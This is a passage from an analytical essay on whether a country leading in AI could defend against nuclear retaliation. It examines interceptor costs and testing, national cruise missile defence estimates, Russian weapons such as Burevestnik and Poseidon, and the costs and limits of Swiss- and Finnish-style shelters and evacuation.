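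But shots are often not independent. If every kill vehicle has the same design flaw, or none can distinguish a warhead from a balloon, every shot will miss for the same reason. Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that such a shared fault disables the entire defence, which otherwise stops 99.9 per cent of warheads. The chance that no warhead arrives falls only from 85 to 81 per cent. A leader who looked only at that chance would miss most of the danger, because all 160 warheads get through one time in twenty. This raises the average number arriving from 0.16 to about eight, and more interceptors of the same kind would barely reduce it.

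AI might make interceptors more or less likely to share the same flaws. A country that used one AI system to design all its interceptors, and put the same recognition software in each, could repeat a single mistake tens of thousands of times. It could also use cheap engineering to deliberately build several quite different designs. The layers of a defense already have different weaknesses, since balloons that confuse a midcourse interceptor do not protect a missile whose engines are still burning, but they may still rely on the same sensors and communications.

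### Could interceptors become cheaper than missiles?

The traditional objection to missile defence is that an attacker can always add missiles for less than it costs to stop them. The cost-exchange ratio measures this as the amount a defender must spend to cancel one unit of the attacker's spending. *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (Pimpale, 2026) argues that a large lead in AI could reverse the attacker's cost advantage. In the paper's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a ratio of ten. If AI cut the interceptor's cost to $100,000 and the rival's missile cost stayed the same, the ratio would fall to one-tenth and the defender could outbuild the attacker.

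He reasons that aerospace companies spend most of their money on intellectual work. Two American rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly, devote 28 to 48 per cent of their spending to research and development and another 21 to 22 per cent to administration. A star tracker, the instrument a satellite uses to find its orientation, can cost over $100,000, though its parts may cost a few thousand. Much of the difference pays for design and testing that AI might do.

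Pimpale's longer essay applies this to particular weapons. He expects the price of a ground-based interceptor to fall from $70 million to about $3 million, and each one to carry many small kill vehicles. For the orbiting layer, he proposes 100,000 interceptors weighing a tonne each. They would cost $10 billion to launch at $100 a kilogram, and another $10 billion to build at $100,000 apiece. He thinks the two layers together could defeat a few dozen missiles that survived a disarming strike, but concedes that they would fail against an intact arsenal.

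The number of interceptors is not the weak point. He supposes that each missile could require 10,000 interceptors, but the American Physical Society's figure for a solid-fuelled missile is 1,600. At that rate, his constellation might handle about 60 missiles launched from one site, with one shot at each.

Pimpale's price forecasts are much more doubtful. If AI made research and administration free at the two rocket companies but left production unchanged, total costs would fall by a factor of only two or three. Pimpale forecasts a tenfold reduction, which would require production to become several times cheaper too. Even that would only bring the $10 million interceptor in his illustration down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Making the interceptor ten times cheaper than the missile, as he describes, would take a hundredfold reduction. Mass production would help, and some of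 his savings don't depend on AI, since he thinks a company like SpaceX could already build the ground-based interceptor for about a quarter of its price. But he also notes that each interceptor needs a silo costing about $21 million, mostly for labour and materials, which automated design would do little to make cheaper.

Launch prices matter just as much. At $1.3 million per interceptor, the figure Stein and colleagues use, and roughly $4,200 a kilogram, SpaceX's current price for a Falcon 9 launch, the same 100,000 one-tonne interceptors would cost about $550 billion, plus some $110 billion a year for replacements. Contrary to the argument, this defence would not be cheap, though an economy that AI had made several times larger could perhaps afford it.

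### Nitze's two tests

In 1985 Paul Nitze, an arms-control adviser to President Reagan, proposed that the United States deploy a missile defence only if it could survive a direct attack and would cost less to expand than the missile force it was meant to stop. Otherwise, a rival would have good reason to attack the defence or build more missiles.

Satellites are vulnerable because they follow predictable orbits, and a rival needs to destroy only those that will be overhead when it launches. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 study by the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, which estimated that small anti-satellite rockets had a cost advantage of about 40 to one over undefended orbiting interceptors. The anti-satellite weapons that Russia and China have tested are probably much more expensive than the ones in that study, so the real advantage may be smaller. Pimpale replies that the defence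 has to face only the forces that survive a first strike, which would be scattered and might have no anti-satellite weapons. But a rival could prepare while the constellation was being built, by putting anti-satellite weapons on its submarines or planning to explode its first warhead in space.

Pimpale compares the cost of an interceptor with that of a whole missile, but a rival with spare room on its missiles can add decoys. If a decoy cost $10,000 and the defence had to use a $100,000 interceptor on it, the defence would be back to spending ten times as much as the rival. Pimpale's best answer is to use lasers to tell decoys from warheads. A pulse would boil off a thin layer of each object's surface, and the recoil would push a balloon decoy off course while barely moving a warhead. If this worked, decoys would have to be heavy, and each one would take up room that the rival could have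 used for a warhead. However, no country has deployed such a system, and much of the cost argument depends on it or on something that works equally well.

AI could also sort the objects by learning what decoys look like. Winter-Levy objects that the rival controls the training data, and can hide its decoys or stage missile tests that mislead the defender's software. He recommended the work of Laura Grego, a physicist who co-chaired the American Physical Society's study, on how attackers and defenders would respond to each other. The study also expressed doubt that the defence would have detailed information about decoys in advance. Better software can't detect a difference between warheads and decoys that the sensors didn't record, so the AI leader would also need better sensors.

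The defense would also take time to build, and Winter-Levy and Lalwani expect rivals to use that time. Pimpale himself expects construction to take three to five years and to be impossible to disguise. His argument relies on the leader answering each countermeasure faster than the rival can produce the next. The leader may be able to design responses that quickly, but is less likely to deploy them in time, since a rival can probably add decoys to existing missiles sooner than the leader can replace tens of thousands of satellites.

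All of this assumes that only the leader's costs fall. If AI cut the cost of the rival's missiles by the same factor as the leader's interceptors, an interceptor would still cost ten times as much as a missile. If the leader's costs fell a hundredfold and the rival's tenfold, both weapons would cost $100,000 and neither side would have an advantage. A rival might achieve that tenfold reduction by stealing designs, or by using AI a few years behind the best. The argument therefore holds only if the leader keeps its lead throughout construction, and Wildeford estimated that China was only about six months behind.

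The leader could still prevail if defence cost more than offence, provided it were rich enough. An economy fifteen times the size of Russia's could sustain spending five dollars for each Russian dollar, but it could not do that against China. AI seems more likely to give a rich country a useful defence against a few dozen surviving warheads than to make missile defence generally cheaper than missiles.

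### What testing could show

To show with 95 per cent confidence that a system intercepts at least 99 per cent of warheads, a defender would need about 300 successful tests in a row. Showing a rate of 99.9 per cent would take about 3,000. The United States has managed 20 intercept tests in about 25 years, at $200 million to $300 million each, so 300 would cost $60 billion to $90 billion. Cheap engineering would help most clearly here. If interceptors cost $3 million each, those for 300 tests would cost about $900 million, excluding targets and test ranges.

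A campaign on that scale could reveal design flaws that all the interceptors share. It could also show how well kill vehicles hit tumbling warheads, or targets in the Earth's shadow, and how well the system handles a dozen targets at once. A separate team could invent decoys and try to defeat the defence, as the JASON group of scientific advisers recommended to the Pentagon.

The defender could not test its defence against the rival's actual decoys unless it had obtained some. It also could not safely reproduce an attack by 160 warheads along their real flight paths, or test how sensors would work after nuclear explosions in space, which a 1963 treaty bans. It would have to simulate those conditions, and the American Physical Society reports that existing simulations use optimistic models of the system and simplified versions of the battlefield. AI could make simulations faster and more detailed,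 but the assumptions about the rival would still come from intelligence. The rival could also change its decoys after the last test, and the defender might not find out until the warheads were in flight.

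## Stopping bombers, cruise missiles and unconventional delivery

A rival that expected to lose nine in ten of its ballistic warheads would look for other ways to deliver warheads. Bombers are the oldest way, but they are large, take hours to arrive and are visible on radar from hundreds of kilometres away, so few air forces would now send one over a well-defended city. Instead, bombers stay outside the defender's reach and release cruise missiles, which are small pilotless jets that steer themselves to a target. Submarines and ships can also launch cruise missiles. Five Russian Tu-95 bombers with eight missiles each could carry all 40 cruise missiles in the test case. Shooting down one bomber before it released its missiles would leave the defender eight fewer to intercept, but the bombers could release them over the Arctic, far from most American fighter bases.

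### Why low-flying missiles are hard to see

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything low and distant. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, calculated in 2021 how far away radars at different heights could detect a missile flying at 300 feet. The range was about 25 nautical miles for a radar ten feet off the ground, 144 for one on a tethered balloon at 10,000 feet, and 323 for one on an aircraft at 60,000 feet. At 900 kilometres an hour, a typical cruise missile speed, those distances give roughly three, 18 and 40 minutes of warning.

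Raising the radar creates a second problem, because a radar that looks down also receives echoes from hills, waves and road traffic. It has to pick out the missile from this clutter. Cruise missiles also reflect little radar energy, and designers can shape them to reflect even less. Detection range depends on the fourth root of the reflecting area, so a missile that reflects one ten-thousandth as much as an airliner can be detected at only a tenth of the distance.

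A short radar horizon is workable for defending a base, because the defenders know where the missile is going, but not for defending a whole country. The Cipher Brief's *The Costly Illusion of the Golden Dome* puts the price of a Patriot battery, the US Army's main air defence unit, at $1.1 billion including missiles, and its range at 42 miles. Covering the roughly three million square miles of the contiguous United States would take about 540 batteries and cost nearly $600 billion, even if their coverage areas never overlapped. Those figures are too low for missiles flying at 300 feet, which a radar on the ground cannot see from 42 miles away.

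### What national coverage would cost

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which analyses spending for Congress, made the standard estimate in *National Cruise Missile Defense* (2021). Its designs combined elevated radars with long-range surface-to-air missiles and fighters on alert. The cheapest would cost $75 billion to $180 billion to buy and run for 20 years. The most expensive would cost $465 billion, according to Breaking Defense's *Costs Of Cruise Missile Defense May Top Benefits, Suggests CBO* (2021), which also gives the number of radars needed for an unbroken perimeter:

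| Radar platform | Height | Needed for an unbroken perimeter |
|---|---|---|
| Ground towers | at least 700 feet, including terrain | 150 sites |
| Tethered balloons | 10,000 feet | 50 sites, 75 balloons |
| Modified airliners | 30,000 feet | 31 patrol orbits, 124 aircraft |
| High-altitude drones | 60,000 feet | 23 patrol orbits, 64 aircraft |
| Satellites | about 600 miles | 78 satellites |

CBO concluded that the technology to defeat cruise missiles already existed, but questioned whether it could be used in time. Because American airspace is full of civilian aircraft, a commander would have to be sure that a radar track was a missile before firing, and would have only minutes to decide. An attacker could also send many missiles at one place. CBO's estimates left out Alaska and Hawaii. Sherman (2021) noted in *CBO says homeland cruise missile defense system 'feasible but expensive'* that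 missiles launched from close to the coast, or from just across the Mexican or Canadian border, could still defeat the system.

CBO also questioned whether the defence was worth buying, because an enemy had easier ways to attack, including ballistic missiles. That was a good objection in 2021, but it is weaker for an AI leader that can already stop most ballistic missiles, because cruise missiles would then be one of its rival's better remaining options.

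*North America Is a Region, Too* (CSIS, 2022) proposes a much cheaper system that would defend a few chosen areas instead of the whole perimeter, at a cost of $32.7 billion over two decades (Defense One, 2022). Each area would be about 500 kilometres across, with 19 sensor towers and its own interceptors, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. Tom Karako, who directs CSIS's missile defence work, told Breaking Defense that the country would never be able to defend "every acre of North America". Defending selected areas makes sense against a conventional attack on ports, bases and command posts, but less sense against nuclear retaliation, because a rival that wants to kill people can choose cities outside those areas.

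The most recent public estimate, published by CBO in May 2026, again covers the whole country. It is for a system that would match President Trump's order for Golden Dome, including 35 regional sectors to give every part of the country some defence against missiles in their final approach. Army Recognition's *U.S. Golden Dome Could Require 7800 Space Interceptors* lists each sector's equipment, including 24 Sentinel air-defence radars, 84 Patriot missiles and 20 SM-6 interceptors. The sectors would cost $187 billion over 20 years. If all 40 cruise missiles in the test case flew at one sector, it could fire two Patriots or SM-6s at each and have 24 left for other threats.

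Very little of this defence exists. According to the Cipher Brief, when a congressional subcommittee asked General Guetlein how many American cities Patriot or the higher-reaching THAAD system now protects, he answered, "Today, none." Washington, D.C., has a separate air defence with extra sensors and ground-based missiles. Sky News Arabia reported in 2026 that the Army had installed Golden Dome's first sensor on American soil, in Virginia. The prototype tracks low-flying missiles and drones by picking up radio signals instead of sending out its own.

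The Pentagon's plan is also narrower than the president's order. Guetlein said in September 2026 that the priority was defending against "a coercive decapitation or rogue nation attack", meaning a surprise strike on the country's leaders or an attack by a state such as North Korea. According to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026), he expects to finish a first stage built from existing systems by 2028 and a second by 2035. Much of the money for 2027 depends on a budget bill that may not pass.

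### Interception rates in recent wars

Ukraine has the longest record against mixed raids of drones and cruise missiles. Its commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, said in August 2024 that his forces had shot down 1,441 of 1,846 Kh-101 and Kh-555 cruise missiles, or 78 per cent, since the start of the full-scale invasion. He said they had also stopped about half of the Kalibr cruise missiles launched from ships and submarines, and about two-thirds of attack drones. These are Ukraine's own figures, and a government at war has reason to overstate its success.

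Israel reported a better result against the roughly 170 drones and 30 cruise missiles that Iran launched along with ballistic missiles in April 2024. The Israeli military said that none of the drones or cruise missiles reached Israeli territory. Israel had advance warning, help from several other air forces, and hundreds of kilometres of Jordanian and Iraqi airspace in which to shoot them down.

Air defences do much worse when an attack is unexpected. In September 2019, drones and cruise missiles struck two Saudi oil facilities, and the Saudi government reported no interceptions. In September 2025, 19 objects entered Polish airspace during a Russian raid on Ukraine. *Golden Dome Missile Shield Passes First Tests, Targets 2028 Launch*, an article by AMAC, an American membership organisation, reports that Poland confirmed shooting down three drones and thought it had probably destroyed a fourth.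 Poland was at peace and its pilots had reason to fire cautiously, so the count is a poor measure of what its weapons could do. But in the first minutes of an attack on American cities, the defences might perform more like Poland's than Ukraine's.

Even the good results would not be good enough against nuclear weapons. A conventional cruise missile that gets through may destroy a power station or an apartment block, and a country that stops 78 per cent of them can keep fighting for years. The Atlantic Council's *Golden Dome is the missile defense the US needs* credits missile defences with saving hundreds or thousands of lives in the recent Middle East war, but defences can do that even if many missiles land. At Ukraine's best rate, about nine of the test case's 40 nuclear missiles would arrive. They would kill about 900,000 people, at the earlier average of 100,000 deaths per warhead.

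A nuclear attacker could also use its first missile to destroy the radars and batteries in the path of the others, or fuse its warheads to explode when an interceptor hits them. Defenders in Ukraine learn from each raid and adjust before the next, sometimes within days, but a nuclear defence would probably have to work the first time.

### Where AI already helps

The clearest gain is in combining sensors. One radar may detect a low-flying missile for only a few seconds before a hill hides it, but software can combine that detection with others from balloons, aircraft and satellites into a single track. The Army's Integrated Battle Command System links sensors and weapons that once worked only in fixed sets. Lieutenant General John Rafferty, who commands the Army's space and missile defence forces, described the aim to Military Times as "any sensor, best shooter" (*US Army support for Golden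 Dome missile shield takes shape*, 2026). Machine learning could also help with the identification problem CBO raised, by comparing each track with flight plans and the normal behaviour of aircraft in the area.

Computers are good at assigning weapons as well. With 40 missiles approaching and several batteries in range, the best choice of which battery should fire at which missile changes every few seconds. *Army Successfully Demonstrates LTAMDS 360° Engagement Capability at White Sands Missile Range* (Ames, 2025) describes an August 2025 test with only one target, which resembled an aircraft. The Army's system took radar data on the target, worked out how to engage it and commanded a Patriot missile that destroyed it.

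Major General Frank Lozano, then in charge of the Army's missile programmes, told Defense News in *Army eyes artificial intelligence to enhance future Golden Dome* (2025) that the Army wanted AI to take over many of the tasks operators perform. He also expected "trigger points" where the software would have to hand a decision back to a person. Firing on an unidentified aircraft over an American city would presumably be one of them, so the slowest step, a human decision, might remain even after the other steps got faster.

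AI has also helped make interceptors cheaper. Ukraine rams Russian attack drones with small drones that cost a few thousand dollars, some of which use image recognition to steer themselves in the last seconds. A Patriot missile costs about $4 million. But the attack drones fly at around 200 kilometres an hour, and a cheap propeller-driven interceptor cannot catch a cruise missile flying more than four times as fast. Price also matters less against nuclear weapons, because a government would fire ten Patriots at one nuclear-armed missile if it had detected the missile in time and had a battery nearby. A country leading in AI would therefore gain more from large numbers of cheap radars, balloons and missile batteries than from cheaper interceptors.

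### Routes around air defence

Russia has spent years developing two nuclear-powered weapons meant to get around American defences. The Burevestnik is a cruise missile with a small reactor in place of a fuel tank, which would let it approach from any direction, including across the southern oceans. Western analysts had counted at least 13 tests by 2019, of which only two were partly successful, according to Censor.NET's *Russia is likely preparing new test of ’Burevestnik’ cruise missile*. An explosion linked to the programme killed seven people in August 2019.

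In October 2025 Russia's top general, Valery Gerasimov, told President Putin that a Burevestnik cruise missile had flown 14,000 kilometres in about 15 hours. Castanet's *Russia has tested a new nuclear-capable missile, Putin and top general say* reported that many Western experts doubted the weapon's reliability. In August 2026 both of Russia's missile-tracking aircraft arrived at its Arctic test site. An analyst told The Insider that this might mean another test was coming (*Russia is preparing another test of its “flying Chornobyl” Burevestnik cruise missile*, 2026).

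If Gerasimov's figures are right, the missile averaged about 930 kilometres an hour, no faster than an ordinary cruise missile. Air-defence batteries around a city could therefore shoot at it as they would at any cruise missile. Its advantage is against a perimeter with gaps in radar coverage, and an AI leader able to build radars cheaply could close those gaps.

Air defences are useless against the other weapon, Poseidon, a nuclear-powered underwater drone the size of a small submarine. Putin claimed a successful test in October 2025, and in May 2026 he said that work on both weapons was in its "final stage", according to TASS's *Russia gradually develops nuclear forces*. Poseidon would threaten ports and coastal cities. Even at 100 kilometres an hour, it would take almost three days to travel 7,000 kilometres, so it is bad for a surprise attack but adequate for retaliation. To stop it,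 a defender would need sensors and weapons along its own coasts, where it controls the water and searching is easier than hunting submarines near Russia.

A country could also hide a weapon in a ship, a truck or a shipping container. In *Considering the Effects of a Catastrophic Terrorist Attack* (2006), Charles Meade and Roger Molander of the RAND Corporation modelled a ten-kiloton bomb exploding in a container at the port of Long Beach, California. The bomb had a tenth of the yield of a test-case warhead, but they estimated that about 60,000 people might die quickly from blast and radiation, and that early costs could exceed $1 trillion. In 2007 Congress required every container bound for the United States to be scanned, but successive governments have postponed the requirement because of the cost and the delays to trade.

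States can also place weapons in advance. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones, which Ukraine says it smuggled into Russia and launched from trucks. Those drones could not have carried nuclear warheads, but the operation showed that an intelligence service can prepare an attack for months inside a hostile police state.

Smuggled bombs are still an awkward deterrent. A hidden bomb deters nobody until its owner reveals that it exists, which would set off a search. The other side might treat a bomb it found as the start of a war. The owner would also have to trust a few agents abroad with a nuclear weapon for years and find a way to maintain it. Governments have preferred missiles for these reasons, though a rival that saw its missiles becoming useless might accept the risks. A country leading in AI could watch shipping and border traffic more closely, but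 any estimate of the share of smuggled weapons it would intercept would be a guess.

### Twenty-six arriving warheads

The test case assumes that the defence stops 75 per cent of the 40 cruise missiles. That is close to Ukraine's best claimed rate and well beyond what the United States could now do across its whole territory. Ten cruise missiles would get through, along with the 16 ballistic warheads that get past a 90 per cent defence, so 26 of the original 200 weapons would reach their targets. At 100,000 deaths each, they would kill 2.6 million people directly, compared with 20 million without any defence. These figures are illustrative and leave out Poseidon, the Burevestnik and smuggled bombs.

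The table keeps ballistic interception at 90 per cent and changes only the cruise missile defence.

| Cruise missiles stopped | Cruise missiles arriving | All warheads arriving | Direct deaths (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | 56 | 5.6 |
| 50% | 20 | 36 | 3.6 |
| 75% | 10 | 26 | 2.6 |
| 90% | 4 | 20 | 2.0 |

Cruise missiles carry a fifth of the warheads fired but more than a third of those that arrive. A rival would notice this and could shift warheads to cruise missiles before the war. If it moved half of its 160 ballistic warheads and the interception rates stayed the same, 38 warheads would arrive instead of 26. But it would need more bombers or submarines to carry the added missiles, and these carriers would have to survive the first strike.

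Twenty-six is also an average. If each interception succeeded or failed independently, between about 17 and 35 warheads would arrive in 95 per cent of such attacks, though a shared fault could let through far more. In the limited variant, an average of 1.3 warheads would arrive, and the chance of stopping all ten would be about one in four.

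## Sheltering and evacuating people

People can survive a nuclear attack by going underground or leaving the cities, and neither requires new technology. The estimate of 2.6 million deaths from 26 arriving warheads assumes that people don't shelter or evacuate.

### What kills people, and how far away

Close to the explosion, the blast causes most deaths by collapsing buildings on the people inside and throwing debris at people outside. For a 100-kiloton warhead detonated at the height assumed earlier, the pressure exceeds five pounds per square inch out to about 3.2 kilometres. The flash of heat arrives before the blast and, on a clear day, can cause third-degree burns on bare skin about four kilometres away. It also starts fires that may merge. The explosion emits a burst of radiation too, but its effects are mostly confined to a smaller area where blast and heat would kill people anyway.

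Fallout kills people much farther away than the blast does. It forms when the fireball touches the ground and draws up soil, which becomes radioactive and drifts back down with the wind. A warhead that explodes high enough to maximise blast damage produces little fallout nearby. If the same warhead exploded on the ground, it would wreck about 13 square kilometres instead of 32, but anyone who stayed outdoors within an area of a few hundred square kilometres downwind could receive a lethal dose. According to *The Effects of Nuclear War*, a 1979 study by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment that Atomic Archive hosts online, people beyond the reach of the blast would have from 30 minutes to more than a day to take cover.

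The dose rate from fallout drops roughly tenfold for each sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion. Suppose that one hour after the explosion, fallout has settled at a place and the dose rate there is three grays per hour. (The gray measures absorbed radiation, and about four grays would kill half of those who received no treatment.) The rate would fall to 0.3 grays per hour after seven hours, 0.03 after two days and 0.003 after two weeks. Someone who spent those two weeks outdoors would absorb about ten grays, four-fifths of it in the first two days.

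A protection factor is the dose a person would receive in the open divided by the dose inside a shelter. A wooden house has a factor of about three, a basement ten or more, and the old American standard for a public fallout shelter was 40. If the dose in the open were about ten grays, people in the house would still absorb more than three, which would kill some of them. People in the fallout shelter would absorb about a quarter of a gray, too little to make them ill.

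A fallout shelter needs only enough earth or concrete between its occupants and the dust. A blast shelter must also withstand the pressure, so it needs a reinforced shell, heavy doors, valves on the air intakes and an exit that still works if the building above collapses. Swiss engineers design ordinary shelters for about 15 pounds per square inch, three times the pressure that wrecks most houses. Shelters this strong would shrink the area where the blast kills people from 32 square kilometres to about eight, or to about ten if the rival exploded the warhead lower to defeat the shelters. The German engineer Norbert Gebbeken (2025) notes in *Die deutsche Schutzraumstrategie* that no ordinary bunker protects against a direct hit.

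### Two countries that built them

Switzerland has about 370,000 shelters, with enough places in principle for everyone who lives there, although some city centres and outlying areas have too few. Most are in the basements of houses and apartment blocks, and owners use them as cellars or playrooms. When a municipality lacks places, anyone who constructs a residential building there must include a shelter or pay CHF 1,400 for each missing place, according to the Federal Office for Civil Protection's *Shelters for the population*.

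Upkeep is a problem even in Switzerland, where some shelters are more than 40 years old and some of their ventilators and gas filters have worn out, according to *Mise en œuvre du concept concernant les ouvrages de protection* (Bundesamt für Bevölkerungsschutz, 2025).

Finland has 50,500 shelters with 4.8 million places, enough for 86 per cent of its population. Kyrenius (2025), in *Suomalaiset väestönsuojat heijastavat aikansa uhka-arvioita*, puts the cost of the whole system at about €4.4 billion, or roughly €900 a place. Property owners paid for it over several decades. Each person gets 0.75 square metres.

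### What a trillion dollars would buy

One forum user who wants robots to build a bunker for every citizen argues that countries already know how to build bunkers and lack only the resources to build enough of them. At $3,000 each, 340 million places would cost about $1 trillion, roughly what the United States spends on its armed forces in a year. If automation cut construction costs tenfold, the total would be about $100 billion.

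European costs suggest that $3,000 is a reasonable price for a basic shelter place. The Swiss fee of CHF 1,400 is lower because it reflects only the average extra cost compared with an ordinary cellar of the same size, according to the Swiss defence department's *Modification de l’ordonnance sur la protection civile (ouvrages de protection)* (DDPS, 2024). *S1-luokan väestönsuojien rakentamiskustannukset 2020* (Rajajärvi, 2020) priced a 66-square-metre shelter in a Finnish apartment building at €1,946 a square metre before tax. DW's *Germany plans new war bunkers* reported a German government estimate that sheltering the whole population would cost €140.2 billion and take 25 years.

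| Estimate | Cost per place | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Switzerland (DDPS) | CHF 1,400 | Extra cost over a normal cellar |
| Finland (Rajajärvi) | about €1,460 | Full cost, about half of it due to shelter rules |
| Germany (DW) | about €1,700 | 210,100 additional bunkers |
| Germany (Gebbeken) | €2,000 to €10,000 | Simple to better-equipped places |

The Finnish and DW figures per place are calculated from published totals. For $3,000, an American would probably get a bunk in a crowded concrete room under a new building, with filtered air and a dry toilet. That would not cover a deep bunker or weeks of supplies. Most Americans live in existing buildings, and digging under those would cost more. DDPS points out that many commuters are far from their assigned shelter during the day, so people would also need places near work, and giving everyone a second place would double the cost.

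A tenfold cost reduction would be difficult. In Rajajärvi's breakdown for a large shelter, planning and fees make up 8 per cent of the cost, and site running costs, overheads and profit another 22 per cent. If AI eliminated all of these, the cost would fall by only 30 per cent. Structural work, including concrete, accounts for nearly half. With Finnish dimensions, each place needs roughly 0.6 cubic metres of concrete. At about $200 a cubic metre, that would use $120 of a $300 budget, before steel, doors or ventilation. Costs could fall tenfold only if automation also made cement, steel and machinery much cheaper.

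But the United States could afford the programme without robots. $1 trillion spread over ten years is about 0.3 per cent of its annual output. Switzerland and Finland required shelters by law, and ordinary construction workers built them. Robots could speed up construction, but the forum claim overstates how much a labour shortage has held it back.

### The dispute over Soviet civil defence

In the late 1970s, some American analysts feared that the Soviet Union could survive a nuclear war by evacuating its cities and sheltering whoever stayed. T. K. Jones, an analyst at Boeing, estimated in 1977 that a full evacuation and hastily dug shelters could keep Soviet deaths to 2 per cent of the population. He later joined the Reagan administration and told a journalist that everyone would survive if there were enough shovels to go around.

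The CIA's *Soviet Civil Defense* (1978) was more cautious. It estimated that Soviet blast shelters could hold 10 to 20 million people, or 10 to 20 per cent of those in cities of more than 100,000. The rest would have to leave, which would take two or three days for most of them and up to a week in the largest cities. The agency found no evidence that any large city had practised an evacuation by moving people.

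The US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) argued that the United States could cancel much of the gain by targeting the evacuees. The table compares the estimates. The Jones and ACDA figures come from Atomic Archive's account, and Jones's percentages are converted using a Soviet population of about 260 million.

| Analyst | Soviet preparations | Soviet deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Jones | Full evacuation, hasty shelters | 5 million |
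| Jones | People walk out of cities for a day and dig shelters | 10 million |
| Jones | People walk out for a day and dig nothing | 70 million |
| CIA | A few hours or less | more than 50 million |
| CIA | A week or more | about half of casualties in the "low tens of millions" |
| ACDA | Evacuation | 25 to 35 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, and the US targets evacuees | about 50 million |
| ACDA | Evacuation, and the US adds reserve weapons and ground bursts | 70 to 85 million |

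Much of the disagreement was about fallout protection. Jones's lowest figure requires nearly everyone to dig shelters, but ACDA assumed that between one-third and two-thirds of evacuees would have little protection. The CIA assumed that the United States would aim at military and economic targets rather than people, and that US forces would stay on ordinary alert during a week-long evacuation of Soviet cities. The agency acknowledged that both assumptions favoured the Soviet Union. None of the estimates covers the long-term problem of keeping survivors alive.

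Officials still disagreed when they wrote up their conclusions. An internal summary published by the U.S. State Department records that ACDA "dissents vigorously from almost everything". Its response is that everyone was guessing about how much destruction there would be. Jones's figures are best read as estimates of what would happen if every part of the Soviet plan worked. ACDA's highest figures show what the United States could have done if it had used its reserve weapons to kill people in the countryside.

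Retargeting would work less well for a rival with only 26 arriving warheads. Jones thought people walking for a day would spread over a circle about 48 kilometres in radius. Evacuees from a city of two million would then average about 270 people per square kilometre, and an air burst that would have killed 100,000 in the city would kill about 9,000. Ground bursts could kill more through fallout, though far fewer if the evacuees had shelters. ACDA's argument depended on an arsenal of thousands of weapons, so evacuation could help an AI leader more than it would have helped the Soviet Union, if there were time to evacuate.

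### Deaths from the 26 warheads

The next table shows estimated direct deaths if people stay in the cities. It assumes air bursts over areas with 3,000 people per square kilometre, and shelters that cut the lethal area from 32 to 10 square kilometres. It leaves out firestorms and fallout. As before, the figures are illustrative.

| Share of people in blast shelters | Deaths per warhead | Deaths from 26 warheads |
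|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | 2.6 million |
| 25% | 83,000 | 2.1 million |
| 50% | 65,000 | 1.7 million |
| All | 30,000 | 0.8 million |

Cold War planners often used a more detailed rule. It assumed that 98 per cent of people die where the pressure exceeds 12 pounds per square inch, half die where it is between 5 and 12, and 5 per cent die where it is between 2 and 5. For people without shelter, this rule gives about 80,000 deaths per warhead, or 2.1 million in all.

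Population density affects the death toll more than the choice between these rules does. In the 2020 census, Houston had about 1,400 people per square kilometre, Los Angeles 3,200 and New York 11,300. If all 26 warheads hit areas as crowded as New York, more than nine million unsheltered people would die, compared with about 1.2 million at Houston's density. The rival can choose its targets but not which warheads get through, so the likely toll depends on the density of all the areas it targets.

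In the limited variant, sheltering everyone would cut the average death toll from 130,000 to about 39,000. That is a large reduction, but even one warhead on one city would reach Bundy's threshold.

### Getting there in time

A long-range missile takes about half an hour to arrive, and one from a nearby submarine may take 10 to 15 minutes. The government has to detect the launch, decide that it is real and warn the public before anyone can move. Walking to a shelter 500 metres away then takes about six minutes, plus any wait at the door. The German government told the Bundestag that older types of bunker could not provide protection close enough to people who had only a few minutes' warning. In May 2026 the cabinet chose to adapt everyday spaces instead, Defence24 reported in *Germany eyes garages, tunnels and subways as shelters* (2026).

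Many existing shelters would not be ready at short notice. Swiss owners have five days to clear theirs out and set them up, and Finnish owners have 72 hours. One Helsinki shelter with room for almost 4,000 people is a swimming hall, and Havtil's *Preparedness in their blood* says that draining the pools and converting it would take a few hours. Robots could build separate shelters to be kept empty and ready, but the country would lose the savings from using the same space for shelter and for storage or sport.

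An AI leader planning to strike first could fill its shelters before attacking, though its rival might notice and launch first. It would not have this advantage if the war began with an attack by the rival, a false alarm or an accident.

### Fire and time underground

Even people who reached a shelter might not survive a firestorm, in which many fires merge and pull in air from all sides. Kyrenius explains that people in a Finnish shelter would close its vents during a fire outside, because the filters do not remove carbon monoxide. But a typical residential shelter can stay sealed for only one or two hours before carbon dioxide from the occupants' breathing becomes dangerous. The 1943 firestorm in Hamburg burned for several hours and killed about 40,000 people, many of them in basement shelters.

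Modern American suburbs may burn less readily than central Hamburg did. But if firestorms at half of the 26 targets killed everyone within the 32 square kilometres, 1.7 million people would die even with universal sheltering, instead of 0.8 million. Bottled oxygen and chemicals that absorb carbon dioxide would let people stay sealed in for longer, but each shelter place would cost more.

Fallout might keep survivors underground for days or weeks. The Swiss civil protection office says people could technically stay in shelters for weeks, but it plans for repeated stays of a few hours to a few days. Sweden's shelters are meant for stays of at least three days, according to MCF's *Good to know about civil defence shelters*. Each person gives off 100 to 120 watts of heat, so 88 people in a 66-square-metre room produce about as much as ten small electric heaters. Kyrenius warns that a long stay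 in a humid summer could harm children and people who are old or ill. The rival could also prolong the stay by firing a few warheads at a time. In the limited variant, it holds 190 warheads in reserve, so nobody would know when it was safe to come out.

Evacuation avoids the crush but is harder to sustain. As Hurricane Rita approached in 2005, roughly three million people left the Houston area, traffic stood still for hours and about 100 people died during the evacuation. Rita's evacuees could go home within days. Evacuees in a nuclear crisis would need housing, clean water and food until it ended, and most work in the cities would stop. If the government brought them back after two weeks and the crisis flared up again, fewer might agree to leave a second time. An attack during the evacuation could also catch people on the road, where they would be less protected than at home.

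One forum advocate proposes that people live in bunkers most of the time. This would largely remove the need to warn people early enough for them to reach shelter, and a country with enough robots could perhaps build underground homes much better than a Swiss cellar. But its citizens would give up most of their lives above ground to guard against a war that their government might be choosing to risk, and an elected government would struggle to persuade them to accept this.

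## Dispersing automated industry

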